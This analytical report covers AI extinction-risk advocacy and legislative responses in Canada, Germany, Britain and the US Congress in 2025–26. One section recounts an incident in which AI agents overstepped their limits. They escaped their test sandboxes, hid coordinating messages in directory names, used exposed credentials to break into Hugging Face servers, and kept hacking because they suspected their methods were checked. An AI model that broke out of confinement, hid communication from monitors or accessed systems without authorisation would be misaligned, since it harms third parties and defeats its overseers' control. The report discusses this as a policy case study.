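AI Governance and Safety Canada (AIGS) had been advocating in Ottawa for about three years when Buteau arrived. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié founded it in 2022 and is still its only paid employee. Its message is broader than ControlAI's. Tessari L'Allié told the ethics committee in January 2026 that Canada should push for global safety measures, build resilience at home, and hold public hearings across the country about the future people want with AI. But AIGS also discusses superintelligence and loss of control, so comparing the two groups does not cleanly test whether blunt messages work better than softer ones.

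AIGS claims a different kind of success. It says the government adopted the top recommendation from each of its 2023 and 2024 policy papers, and that few other organisations were calling for these steps. If this is true, it is a bigger achievement than a list of names, because governments can ignore signatures but act on the policies they adopt. However, AIGS does not say which recommendations it means or how it knows that its papers led the government to adopt them. In a reply to the group's account, a former adviser to a senator who follows AI closely did confirm having come across its work on the job.

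In the autumn and winter of 2025–26, a part-time coordinator helped AIGS send hundreds of emails to legislators, which led to dozens of meetings and then six invitations to testify. García Martínez had found that persistent cold emails work on British MPs, and they evidently work on Canadian ones too, even with a broader message. ControlAI reached far more people, but it had a full-time briefer backed by an international organisation. AIGS took in about $80,000 in 2025, and on 1 September that year its bank account was empty and Tessari L'Allié had reached the limit on three credit cards.

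AIGS reports that it could not find sponsors for a planned series of public conversations about AI. Its attempt to make AI an issue in the 2025 election got almost no attention, because the election centred on who could best stand up to Donald Trump. AIGS also acknowledges that superintelligence "has yet to become a political priority in Ottawa", although a growing number of parliamentarians have had briefings and expressed concern.

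### Germany

ControlAI's entry in the German parliament's lobby register covers donations from February 2025, but it is unclear when the briefings began. One employee runs the work in Germany. In March 2026 ControlAI wrote that the number of legislators it had briefed in Canada and Germany had risen from about 50 to more than 100 in two months. This figure must combine both countries, since the total for all countries was then 279 and Britain accounted for about half. Buteau had briefed most of the rest, so the German share was probably a few dozen at most, out of 630 members of the Bundestag.

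The German statement was carelessly copied from the Canadian one. In April 2026 it said that protecting Germans must be a national security priority, and then that "Canada should negotiate" the ban. The same page invited members of the House of Lords to sign. It listed one supporter, the Social Democrat Matthias David Mieves. Surely few legislators had been shown a page with these errors, so having one supporter is almost no evidence of how Germans respond to the message.

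The German government has nevertheless taken some of the same steps as Canada's. It signed the UN statement and is helping to pay for LawZero. The German campaign, with one campaigner and one named supporter, is unlikely to be the reason for either.

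## How has the extinction warning fared in the US Congress?

Most of the companies trying to build superintelligence are American, so Congress could stop them directly, while Britain, Canada and Germany mostly have to ask for a treaty. The extinction warning has not yet changed US law, but Sanders, who has run for president twice, now repeats it and has introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Casar is the bill's only other known sponsor in Congress. More moderate bills would require outside testing of companies' models and let the government block dangerous ones. Their sponsors talk mainly about public safety and national security.

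### What members were saying before 2026

An independent researcher has tried to work out what every member of Congress thinks about AI. The researcher spent a few hundred dollars having Claude Sonnet 4.5 search the web for each member's public statements. That model dates from autumn 2025, so the results probably describe Congress at around the end of that year. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored each member on how seriously they took artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work), how much they worried about a risk to all of humanity, and how far they saw AI as a race with China. The researcher compared these scores with a standard measure of how left-wing or right-wing each member is.

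Few members of Congress took AGI seriously. Claude found nothing substantial from 151 of them, more than a quarter, and the researcher identified only about 20 who seemed to expect very powerful AI. Awareness was not partisan, since the published list names ten Republicans, ten Democrats and Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats.

Worry about the danger was more partisan. The researcher describes ten of the 11 people on the Democratic side as at least somewhat concerned about safety, compared with four of the ten Republicans, including one marked only as "maybe". The other six Republicans mainly wanted to beat China. One of them, Bruce Westerman of Arkansas, thought humankind might have been better off without AI, but concluded that it was too late to undo and the race had begun. If campaigners convince a member like Westerman that superintelligence is close, he may decide that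 America should build it faster.

Some of the labels rest on weak evidence. Dan Crenshaw is on the list because of a 2023 podcast. Josh Hawley is quoted as saying that "Americanism" cannot coexist with a "transhumanist revolution", which isn't obviously about extinction. Mike Rounds counts as somewhat concerned because he fears that "bad guys" will use AI to create pandemics, which is a fear of misuse. The researcher checked many of the quotations and found few errors, but calls the scores noisy.

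A search of public statements also cannot detect private worry. If ControlAI is right that legislators stay silent for fear of looking foolish, some of the 151 were already alarmed, and the search would count them with members who had never thought about the subject.

### Who has briefed Congress

ControlAI says it briefed 18 members of Congress and more than 90 congressional offices in about nine months. The 18 are about 3 per cent of all members, compared with the 9 per cent of legislators it has briefed in Britain and the 30 per cent in Canada. If the 90 offices include those of the 18 members, the campaigners met only staff at about four-fifths of them. García Martínez met only staff in one introductory briefing out of ten.

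Meeting staff is normal in Washington, and Akash and the later volunteers did it too. It can be useful because aides draft bills and advise members on how to vote. But an aide cannot sign a statement or make a speech in the member's name without permission, so it is harder for ControlAI to make its usual request for a public signature at the end of the first meeting. ControlAI's American figures also don't include what the 18 members did after their briefings.

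Members discussed the danger among themselves on 16 April 2026, at a House Oversight subcommittee roundtable. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) names eight members who spoke, four from each party. Most had other worries. James Walkinshaw, a Democrat, was alarmed that federal workers might be giving sensitive data to chatbots. William Timmons, a Republican, asked about fake pornography, and Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, raised the war with Iran and AI's energy use. Min feared "a revolution" if Congress did not prepare for the effects on ordinary people.

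Eli Crane, a Republican and former Navy SEAL, was the only one quoted asking about human survival. He asked whether anyone on the panel thought the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us," though he wanted the government to pay for safety research. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a former Pentagon official, warned that the country could lose its lead in AI if Congress neglected national security. None of the quoted panellists made the case about extinction risk that García Martínez makes to British MPs.

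Sanders arranged a different panel in September. He wrote to colleagues that Congress needed "serious discussions about this issue" and invited members of both parties to a closed briefing. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) lists three planned speakers: Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack. The briefing took place in the week of 14 September, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), which mentions "experts" without naming them. No list of the members who attended seems to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether Sanders reached sceptics or colleagues who already agreed with him.

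On 15 September Sanders also spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference in Washington on AI legislation. Cappelletti reports that Sanders attended a conference on AI that week alongside Republicans, including Steve Bannon, who once worked in Trump's White House. Sanders and Bannon agree on little else. Republicans who worry about AI can now point to Bannon as someone on the right who shares their concern.

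Other groups were writing to the Senate at the same time. On 16 September, a coalition told Senate leaders that the most advanced AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published the letter, whose varied signatories include Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies. ControlAI is not listed among them.

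The coalition asked for less than ControlAI does. It wanted binding safety standards written by the government, mandatory independent testing, and freedom for states to pass stronger laws. Unlike those who signed the British campaign statement, the letter's signatories made the claim about humanity themselves, although they qualified it with "plausibly".

The companies were lobbying too. LaCasse reports that on 9 September OpenAI emailed congressional offices, urging members to pass "foundational AI safety legislation". Both the coalition and OpenAI were asking Congress to act that month, but OpenAI was not asking for a ban on what it was trying to build.

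### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had earlier proposed stopping companies from building AI data centres until Congress passed a safety law. Sanders' bill with Casar goes much further. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* calls him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. Sanders and Casar announced the bill on 3 September and introduced the text on 23 September.

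The definition of superintelligence changed in those three weeks. In their first summary, Sanders and Casar included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. OpenAI released its Astra model the same day, and its president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to count as AGI. The original wording could therefore have banned a newly released product. Under the later text, a system must beat human performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026).

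A system would also count as superintelligent if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The first summary mentioned only disempowerment, with overthrowing the US government as an example. Adding "destruction" puts the extinction warning into the law itself, whereas Sobel's draft in Britain leaves it out.

The ban would be permanent. The bill would also immediately pause work on any AI system trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations, the threshold at which García Martínez had wanted Britain to require a licence. This pause would end only when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written clear rules. The pause would probably be long, because setting up a cabinet department takes time even when the president supports it.

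After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build an advanced model. It would have to submit its plans before development began and get final approval before releasing the model to the public. The department would watch for dangerous capabilities at every stage and supervise their removal. It would also work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence everywhere.

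Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", meaning the loss of the right to do business. Sobel's draft is harsher on individuals, allowing life sentences, but would let a guilty company pay a fine and stay in business.

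Sen. Bernie Sanders also became blunter during September. His office's first announcement warned of "potentially cataclysmic results" and of bioweapons that could kill tens of millions of people, but it did not use the words "extinction" or "existential". When he introduced the bill, he said that AI was "an existential threat to humanity". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that he also spoke to journalists that day about a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic, and about threats to democracy and the financial system.

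Several AI company employees endorsed the bill. In statements that Cappelletti quotes, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thought superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly and did not want anyone to take the gamble. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, considered an existential catastrophe the most likely result of the current path. These endorsements are some evidence against the suspicion that only outsiders or publicity-seeking bosses give such warnings, though a handful of employees cannot speak for their colleagues.

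The bill found less support among professional lobbyists. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, gave the sponsors credit for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary". His group did not endorse the ban, although it had signed the letter about "plausibly existential" risks a week earlier.

Members of Congress have been at least as cautious. In August, Casar led dozens of lawmakers in a letter demanding information from OpenAI and Anthropic about AI systems that had escaped their controls, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. But the ban, which would close the laboratories' most important projects, still had no cosponsors as the November elections approached, and none have been reported since.

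The bill combines a ban on superintelligence with a new department, prison sentences and a pause, and some members may object to those measures rather than to the ban. The lack of cosponsors is therefore weak evidence of what members think about extinction. Cappelletti judged the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules.

### Would the bill ban AI that people already use?

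The bill would also bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which means a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six such traits, including the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify its own functions.

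In the libertarian magazine Reason, Del Schlangen objects that this would outlaw today's AI. The evidence is in the sponsors' own September press release, where they wrote that current models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list. On a plain reading, a company that already uses a model to design and run experiments for the next one would be committing an offence by keeping the model on its servers, even if the model had never harmed anyone.

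Schlangen adds that the criminal penalties cover reckless conduct as well as deliberate violations. Covering recklessness matters more here than in most laws because companies often discover what a model can do only after training it. An engineer would need to know how much testing was enough to avoid a charge of recklessness, and the phrase "could lead to" does little to clarify that.

Neither sponsor seems to have answered this objection directly. The closest either came was two months earlier, when Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke of the "medical breakthroughs" the technology might bring. The bill would not pause a small program that reads X-rays, since it would have none of the six traits, but that does not help a company whose general-purpose model is good at both medicine and hacking.

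The sponsors could reasonably reply that they intend to restrict some existing systems, since they believe the companies have already lost control of them. The department could supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that a company might keep a model if it could remove the forbidden capability. But hacking is hard to separate from ordinary programming skill. Sobel's draft calls only for proportionate precautions, whereas the American text appears to ban any system that can hack. Schlangen's criticism is sound on this point, and a workable law would need thresholds.

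Casar later proposed a narrower "skinny bill" in an interview released on 11 November. It would ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better AI systems with ever less human help, and he thought it might attract Republicans. When the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed back to the larger bill, which Schlangen notes mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it.

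### The milder bills

On the day Sanders and Casar announced their ban, the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler announced the Stop Rogue AI Act in the House. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish guidelines for using AI agents safely. A hospital that used an agent to manage appointments could look up what permissions to give it and how to monitor it, but neither the hospital nor the agent's developer would have to follow the guidelines.

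The bill's title is close to the campaigners' fear of losing control, but the remedy it proposes would not stop a company from building a superintelligence. The bill shows that a member of Congress can respond to frightening news about AI with very little political risk. There is no sign that it has advanced since September.

Lawmakers from both parties had already cooperated on a stronger measure. On 23 July the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), published by Lieu's office, presents the bill as a response to AI that can cause "catastrophic harm". Lieu chose this milder phrase even though he had signed a statement about extinction before ControlAI began its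 campaign and has said that AI could "destroy the world, literally".

By early December, three more comprehensive bills were under discussion. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The table compares them with the two bills from 3 September.

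| Bill | Sponsors | Main danger named | What it would do | Progress by 4 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | An existential threat from AI beyond human control | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI | Introduced in September |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Gottheimer (Democrat), Lawler (Republican) | AI agents that go rogue | Publish voluntary guidelines | Announced in September |
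| FRONTIER Act | Trahan (Democrat) | Catastrophes, including from weapons | Have independent bodies check models, without binding federal safety standards | Revised after a first version in July |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff (Democrat) | The "most dangerous" AI development | Require approval before release | Introduced on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Threats to public safety, infrastructure and national security | Put government testers inside companies and allow limits on the pace of development | Discussion draft |

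The FRONTIER Act began with the widest support. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it on 23 July, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The July text, in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. For example, an AI model might help someone make a biological or nuclear weapon. Human extinction would meet that definition, but so would a chemical attack on one crowded station, and a company could put most of its effort into preventing the smaller disaster.

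The July bill pleased groups that want private experts to check AI companies. On the site Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom praised it for creating a market of independent verifiers. The think tank FAI also thought it unusually promising and better than its predecessor, a draft of nearly 300 pages that critics had attacked for overriding state laws.

ARI objected that the new version still overrode some of those laws immediately, although the private checks meant to replace them would take years to set up. It also complained that developers could still decide whether to release a model that posed a serious threat. Trahan's revision deals with both complaints, but it has no Republican sponsors. Obernolte, who led the first version with her, was still in talks about the revision in early December.

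Schiff had paid attention to the extinction warning well before he introduced the MONITOR Act. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) recalls hearing "about the existential threat to humankind for years" from companies and workers in California, then turns to rogue agents, employment, energy costs and competition with China. The announcement of his bill promised "commonsense regulations", according to Targeted News Service, but the licensing system would be strict. A company would need permission to release a finished powerful model, even if nobody had yet shown that it was dangerous.

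Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, and it is the only one with sponsors from both parties. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. That could catch a dangerous system much earlier than a check before public release, which matters because a model can help build its successor, or escape, while still in the laboratory. Developers would also be liable if their models harmed other people through actions that no one intended.

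Beyond testing, the bill would allow the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, to limit how fast a company's models may grow in capability and to require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues judge that the Center could in effect ban fully automated AI research, which is the first trait on the Sanders–Casar list.

The sponsors did not present their bill as a way to prevent extinction. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs names public safety, critical infrastructure and national security. Maloy, the Republican, argues that companies should show "they've done their homework" and that Utah should be free to set its own safeguards. But Don Beyer had earlier said that Congress could not afford to ignore researchers who worry about "the end of humanity",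 even if the chance was only one in a thousand. Beyer seems to have taken the blunt warning seriously and then worked with colleagues who describe the danger in softer terms, so the bill is not a clear success for either kind of message.

Most of the bill would also be slow to start, taking effect only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a dangerous model almost at once. If the campaigners are right that companies may build superintelligence before 2030, the 18-month delay would use up much of the time left.

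Another proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would only give the government better information, by having the same Center track how far AI systems can carry out AI research by themselves. The Office of Rep. Whitesides calls it a direct response to a July statement by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, who wanted governments to develop the means to deliberately slow such research.

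None of the bills is close to becoming law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that 11 AI bills passed House committees over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by 17 September. One of the measures he describes sounds like the first FRONTIER Act, as it would require developers of advanced AI to report incidents and accept outside audits. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not passed by then will expire, so the sponsors of all five bills in the table will almost certainly have to start again.

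### How Trump and the leaders of Congress responded

President Trump adopted the campaigners' term "superintelligence" but rejected their conclusion. At the United Nations on 22 September, he condemned a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He said he would call the technology "superintelligence" because "artificial" made it sound fake, and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Sanders uses the word for a machine that he thinks nobody should build, whereas Trump uses it for a technology that he wants America to develop before China does. Sanders told Cappelletti that the president had "very little understanding" of the issue and was mainly worried about the economic cost of slowing down.

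Trump's officials have acted more cautiously than his speech suggests. They had spent months dismissing warnings about national security risks from AI, but *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) traces a change of tone to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model, which was unusually good at hacking. By December, a White House body called the SI Force had given leading developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues describe Schiff's licensing system as a way to put the administration's current approach into law.

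These steps overlap with what the campaigners want, but a company that satisfied its auditors could still go on to build superintelligence.

The extinction warning has had a more direct effect in the Senate. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. According to LaCasse, the negotiators were the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader. People who knew about the talks said the main motive was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who warned of human extinction. But Klobuchar publicly promised only "commonsense guardrails", and three months later Hashim and colleagues did not count any such bill among the serious ones.

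The clearest response from a party leader in the House was procedural. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, was reportedly open to creating a select committee on AI with the power to subpoena witnesses and documents. Lieu and Bill Foster, a physicist who worked with neural networks in the 1990s, led the push for it. Some Democrats on existing committees may resist because they would lose influence over AI. There is little record of Republican House leaders responding to the extinction warning. They control the timetable and had not brought any of the 11 bills to a vote by mid-September.

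Democrats will take control of Congress in January, so Jeffries should soon be able to decide whether the select committee goes ahead. In arguing for it, Foster says AI is often the first thing voters mention to him. A ban would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, as would each of the three comprehensive bills.

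## How much of the change came from the campaigns and how much from events?

Far more legislators were speaking about the dangers of AI in autumn 2026 than two years earlier. ControlAI had been briefing them throughout that period. But within a few months of it, AI agents also broke into another company's servers, a researcher left Anthropic warning that AI could kill everyone, and the heads of four leading AI companies called for a slowdown. The campaigns deserve most of the credit for what British and Canadian legislators signed before July 2026, but events did far more to cause the alarm in Washington that September. The letter asking Andy Burnham to back a ban would probably not have happened without both the campaigns and the events.

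### The missing comparison

To measure what a briefing achieved, we would have to know what the legislator would have done without it. Suppose a Labour MP meets ControlAI in October 2025, signs the campaign statement that afternoon, and signs the letter to Burnham the following September. The meeting very likely produced the first signature, since the MP had never heard of the statement before. It is harder to tell whether the meeting produced the second, because by then the MP had also read about the runaway agents and the resignation, and might have signed a similar letter from anyone.

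The fair way to measure ControlAI's effect is to choose at random which legislators it invites first. It has too few staff to meet everyone at once, so most legislators have to wait anyway. If it invited half of a parliament in spring and the other half in autumn, both halves would hear the summer's news, and a large difference between them in August would have to come from the invitations. The comparison would have to include invited legislators who declined. Those who accept a meeting are probably more interested in AI to begin with, so comparing only briefed MPs with the rest would not isolate the effect of the briefings. ControlAI can no longer run this test in Britain, because it wrote to every legislator there at the start, but it could in Congress, where it has met only 18 of 535 members.

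Without an experiment, the best evidence is the order in which things happened. A scandal cannot have caused a signature that came before it. It is harder to infer that a scandal caused a bill that appeared just after it, because the bill may have been in preparation for months.

### The agents that left their test

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the July incident grew out of a test of how well its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, an AI agent must break into software and bring back a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and the agents rarely gave up on them. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no internet access. But the sandboxes could all reach one shared service that supplied software packages. During training in May, agents had begun leaving notes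 for each other there and had found a way to reach the internet through it.

In early July the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the notes, and restarted the tests without understanding what the notes had been for. By 8 July the agents were exchanging messages again, this time hidden in directory names. Two days later one of them found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed on the web, and shared them with the others. The agents combined these with previously unknown software flaws and were soon running their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers to search for the test's solutions, which one agent called "arguably unauthorized" in its recorded reasoning.

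Most of the agents already had the right answers by then. They kept hacking because they had worked out that the test might also check how they got those answers. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the attack did nothing to improve their scores.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI learned of its own part only after an alert on 19 July, and made it public two days later. When that alert came, the agents had been back online for 11 days, longer than the week early reports gave. OpenAI had earlier chances to stop them. One of its teams saw forbidden internet access in late May. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

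No human told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so the incident is a far better illustration for campaigners than a laboratory experiment. García Martínez previously had to persuade MPs that nobody programs such behaviour. The incident is much weaker as evidence about extinction, since the agents were trying to get test answers and hurt nobody. OpenAI called it a "warning shot". In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman describes it as the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and says it forced the company to pause training.

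A week after OpenAI's disclosure, AI company employees published their statement on slowing automated AI research, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, according to Fortune (2026). John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge", the same reason ControlAI gives for publishing its lists.

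This movement towards rules began before the incident. On the day Hugging Face disclosed the breach, before anyone outside knew whose agents were responsible, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind already agreed on the outline of an outside testing system. By then, Trump's officials had improvised restrictions on new models twice that summer because they feared cyberattacks.

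The incident also prompted little response from Congress. In *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, Irwin (2026) described members on 4 September as busy with other things and the Senate as away until the 14th. The same day, Reuters revealed that OpenAI agents had also hijacked a German website in May, and that the company had known for weeks without telling anyone.

### A resignation and four company heads

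On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that many executives say so privately but use milder words with the press. Two colleagues who were staying at the company publicly agreed with him that evening. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that the company did not yet have a plan to make superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, another team leader, said senior employees were generally the most worried, as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports.

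Critics suspected a publicity stunt ahead of Anthropic's public share sale. Coxon had a good answer: he had left two months before he would have received any shares (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). His post had more than 110 million views within days.

Hinton, Altman and Amodei had signed a shorter version of the warning in 2023, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why this one spread when so many others had not. Public agreement from current employees must have helped, and the summer's news probably did too. In its story on the resignation, PBS News reminded readers that both OpenAI and Anthropic had recently admitted to models breaking out of their tests. A reader who knew about Hugging Face had a reason to take Coxon seriously, so it would be a mistake to treat the two events as separate causes and try to measure each.

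Irwin found Congress quiet, but a week later Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, quoted a House Democrat who wanted to act "with urgency". The Senate talks on a safety bill were largely a response to Coxon. Even the July attack got renewed attention when Senator Josh Hawley sent Altman 16 questions about it in connection with a planned Senate subcommittee investigation (LaCasse).

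On Saturday 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to slow down. He gave two reasons. AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a swarm of agents might do. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet, causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His plan had three steps:

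1. AI companies would give outside evaluators permanent access, like that of employees. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, with help from governments where the law made this difficult.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China.

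Elon Musk replied within about an hour that "Dario is right", Altman agreed at lunchtime, and Hassabis agreed in the evening (Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing" but did not want a few companies to control it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta thought each company should handle its own safety, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said that "we don't need any new laws" (Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they did not, he would regard the appeal as an attempt to get rules that suited them.

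None of these men asked for what ControlAI wants. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and that the idea of a pause had made little sense in 2023. He also wanted democracies to slow down by no more than their lead over China. Still, legislators who had not supported limits because they thought the industry would never accept them now had much less reason to hold back. Campaigners deserve little credit for this, because Amodei's two reasons came from what AI companies had seen their own systems do.

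### What came first

The table sets the main political outcomes against the two events that legislators talked about most.

| Date | Outcome | Campaigners' known part | After the July incident? | After the resignation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 9 December 2025 | 100 names on the British statement | ControlAI wrote it and asked for signatures | No | No |
| January 2026 | Two Lords debates on superintelligence | ControlAI helped the openers | No | No |
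| 18 March | NC12, the data centre amendment, with 11 co-sponsors | ControlAI helped to draft it | No | No |
| June | Canadian statement, with more than 30 supporters | ControlAI wrote it and asked for signatures | No | No |
| 3 September | Sanders and Casar announce their ban | None known | Yes | No |
| 8 September | Sobel introduces his ban | ControlAI drafted it | Yes | Same day |
| 11 September | More than 70 MPs and peers ask Burnham to back Sobel | ControlAI published the letter | Yes | Yes |
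| 30 November | Burnham calls for humans to keep control of AI | None known | Yes | Yes |

The summer's events can't explain the changes up to June 2026, because those changes came first. The case for ControlAI's influence is also stronger than the timing suggests, because it gathered its first hundred signatures in an unfavourable year. According to The Canadian Press, extinction warnings had largely faded from the headlines once Trump took office in January 2025 and governments turned to the economic benefits of AI. General news about AI kept growing and may have made some legislators more willing to listen. But they signed a text that ControlAI had written, usually after ControlAI had contacted them, and there is no obvious alternative explanation for those signatures.

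Support for bans is harder to attribute to either campaigns or events. Peers were already asking for a ban in January, and about 33 Canadian legislators had signed up to one by June, so the idea did not need a scandal to win support. Coxon's resignation cannot have prompted Sobel's bill, which he had announced in July. In September, the number of British legislators supporting a ban grew from a handful of peers in a debate to more than 70 signatories. But ControlAI's request to them changed at the same time as the news. ControlAI does not seem to have asked British legislators to sign a call for a ban before September, so nobody knows whether 50 of them would have signed one in June.

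Canada offers a partial check, because the request there stayed the same. If the events had turned many legislators into supporters of a ban, the Canadian list should have grown quickly in September, but it grew only slowly. Even allowing for the summer break, news alone evidently does not add many names to a list, and someone still has to ask legislators for their support.

In Washington, events seem to account for more of the change. ControlAI had reached few members, and the reaction came within three days of the resignation. Several of the people who led it had been worried for years, independently of ControlAI. Ted Lieu repeated his call for a kill switch that week, and Hawley and Richard Blumenthal used the moment to demand a vote on an AI bill they already had (Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). But PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*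 (2026) reported that neither Trump nor congressional leaders were in a hurry to act on 15 September.

Burnham's shift in November also probably owes more to events than to briefings. He wanted nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026), and cited his own AI Security Institute when explaining why. ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office by May, but that was under his predecessor.

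### Did the briefings prepare legislators to act?

Campaigners can answer that a scandal passes quickly unless someone is ready to use it. On this view, the 2025 briefings mattered most in September 2026, when a group of MPs and peers already understood the problem and had a bill to support.

The contrast between London and Washington gives this some support. When the news broke, British legislators had a finished bill, a list of sympathetic colleagues and an organisation that could publish a letter within three days. The senators who began negotiating in response to Coxon had to start almost from nothing, and their bill has not become one of the serious proposals. But this compares only two cases, and Congress differs from Parliament in many other ways. It is also much easier to gather 70 names for a bill that the government will certainly block than to write one that could pass the Senate.

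ControlAI could find out more from its own records, since it knows which of the people who signed the letter to Burnham had met its staff before July. It could compare the legislators it had already briefed with those who had accepted a meeting but had not yet had it when the news broke, who were presumably about as interested. If the briefings prepared people, those already briefed should have signed the letter, tabled questions or spoken in debates more often that September than those still waiting. They should also have been more specific, for example by asking about automated AI research rather than demanding that ministers "do something".

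Outsiders could try a rougher version in Canada. The lobbying register there names many of the legislators Samuel Buteau met, and the official record of debates shows who spoke about extinction after 8 September. Nobody seems to have tried this.

Legislators who were still waiting for a briefing might also have caught up by November, in which case the briefings brought support forward by some months without increasing it. A campaigner who expects superintelligence before 2030 would still consider those months valuable.

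### Ministers' other visitors

AI companies met British ministers far more often than campaigners did. lgonza and a co-author went through the government's published lists of ministers' meetings for October 2024 to December 2025, together with the register of consultant lobbyists. They found that AI companies and their allies had at least 530 meetings with ministers about AI. The science and technology department held 314 of these, or about five a week, and industry voices outnumbered others there by 8.7 to one. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings at the department, while everyone outside industry had 28 between them. ControlAI had none there and about one in the whole government.

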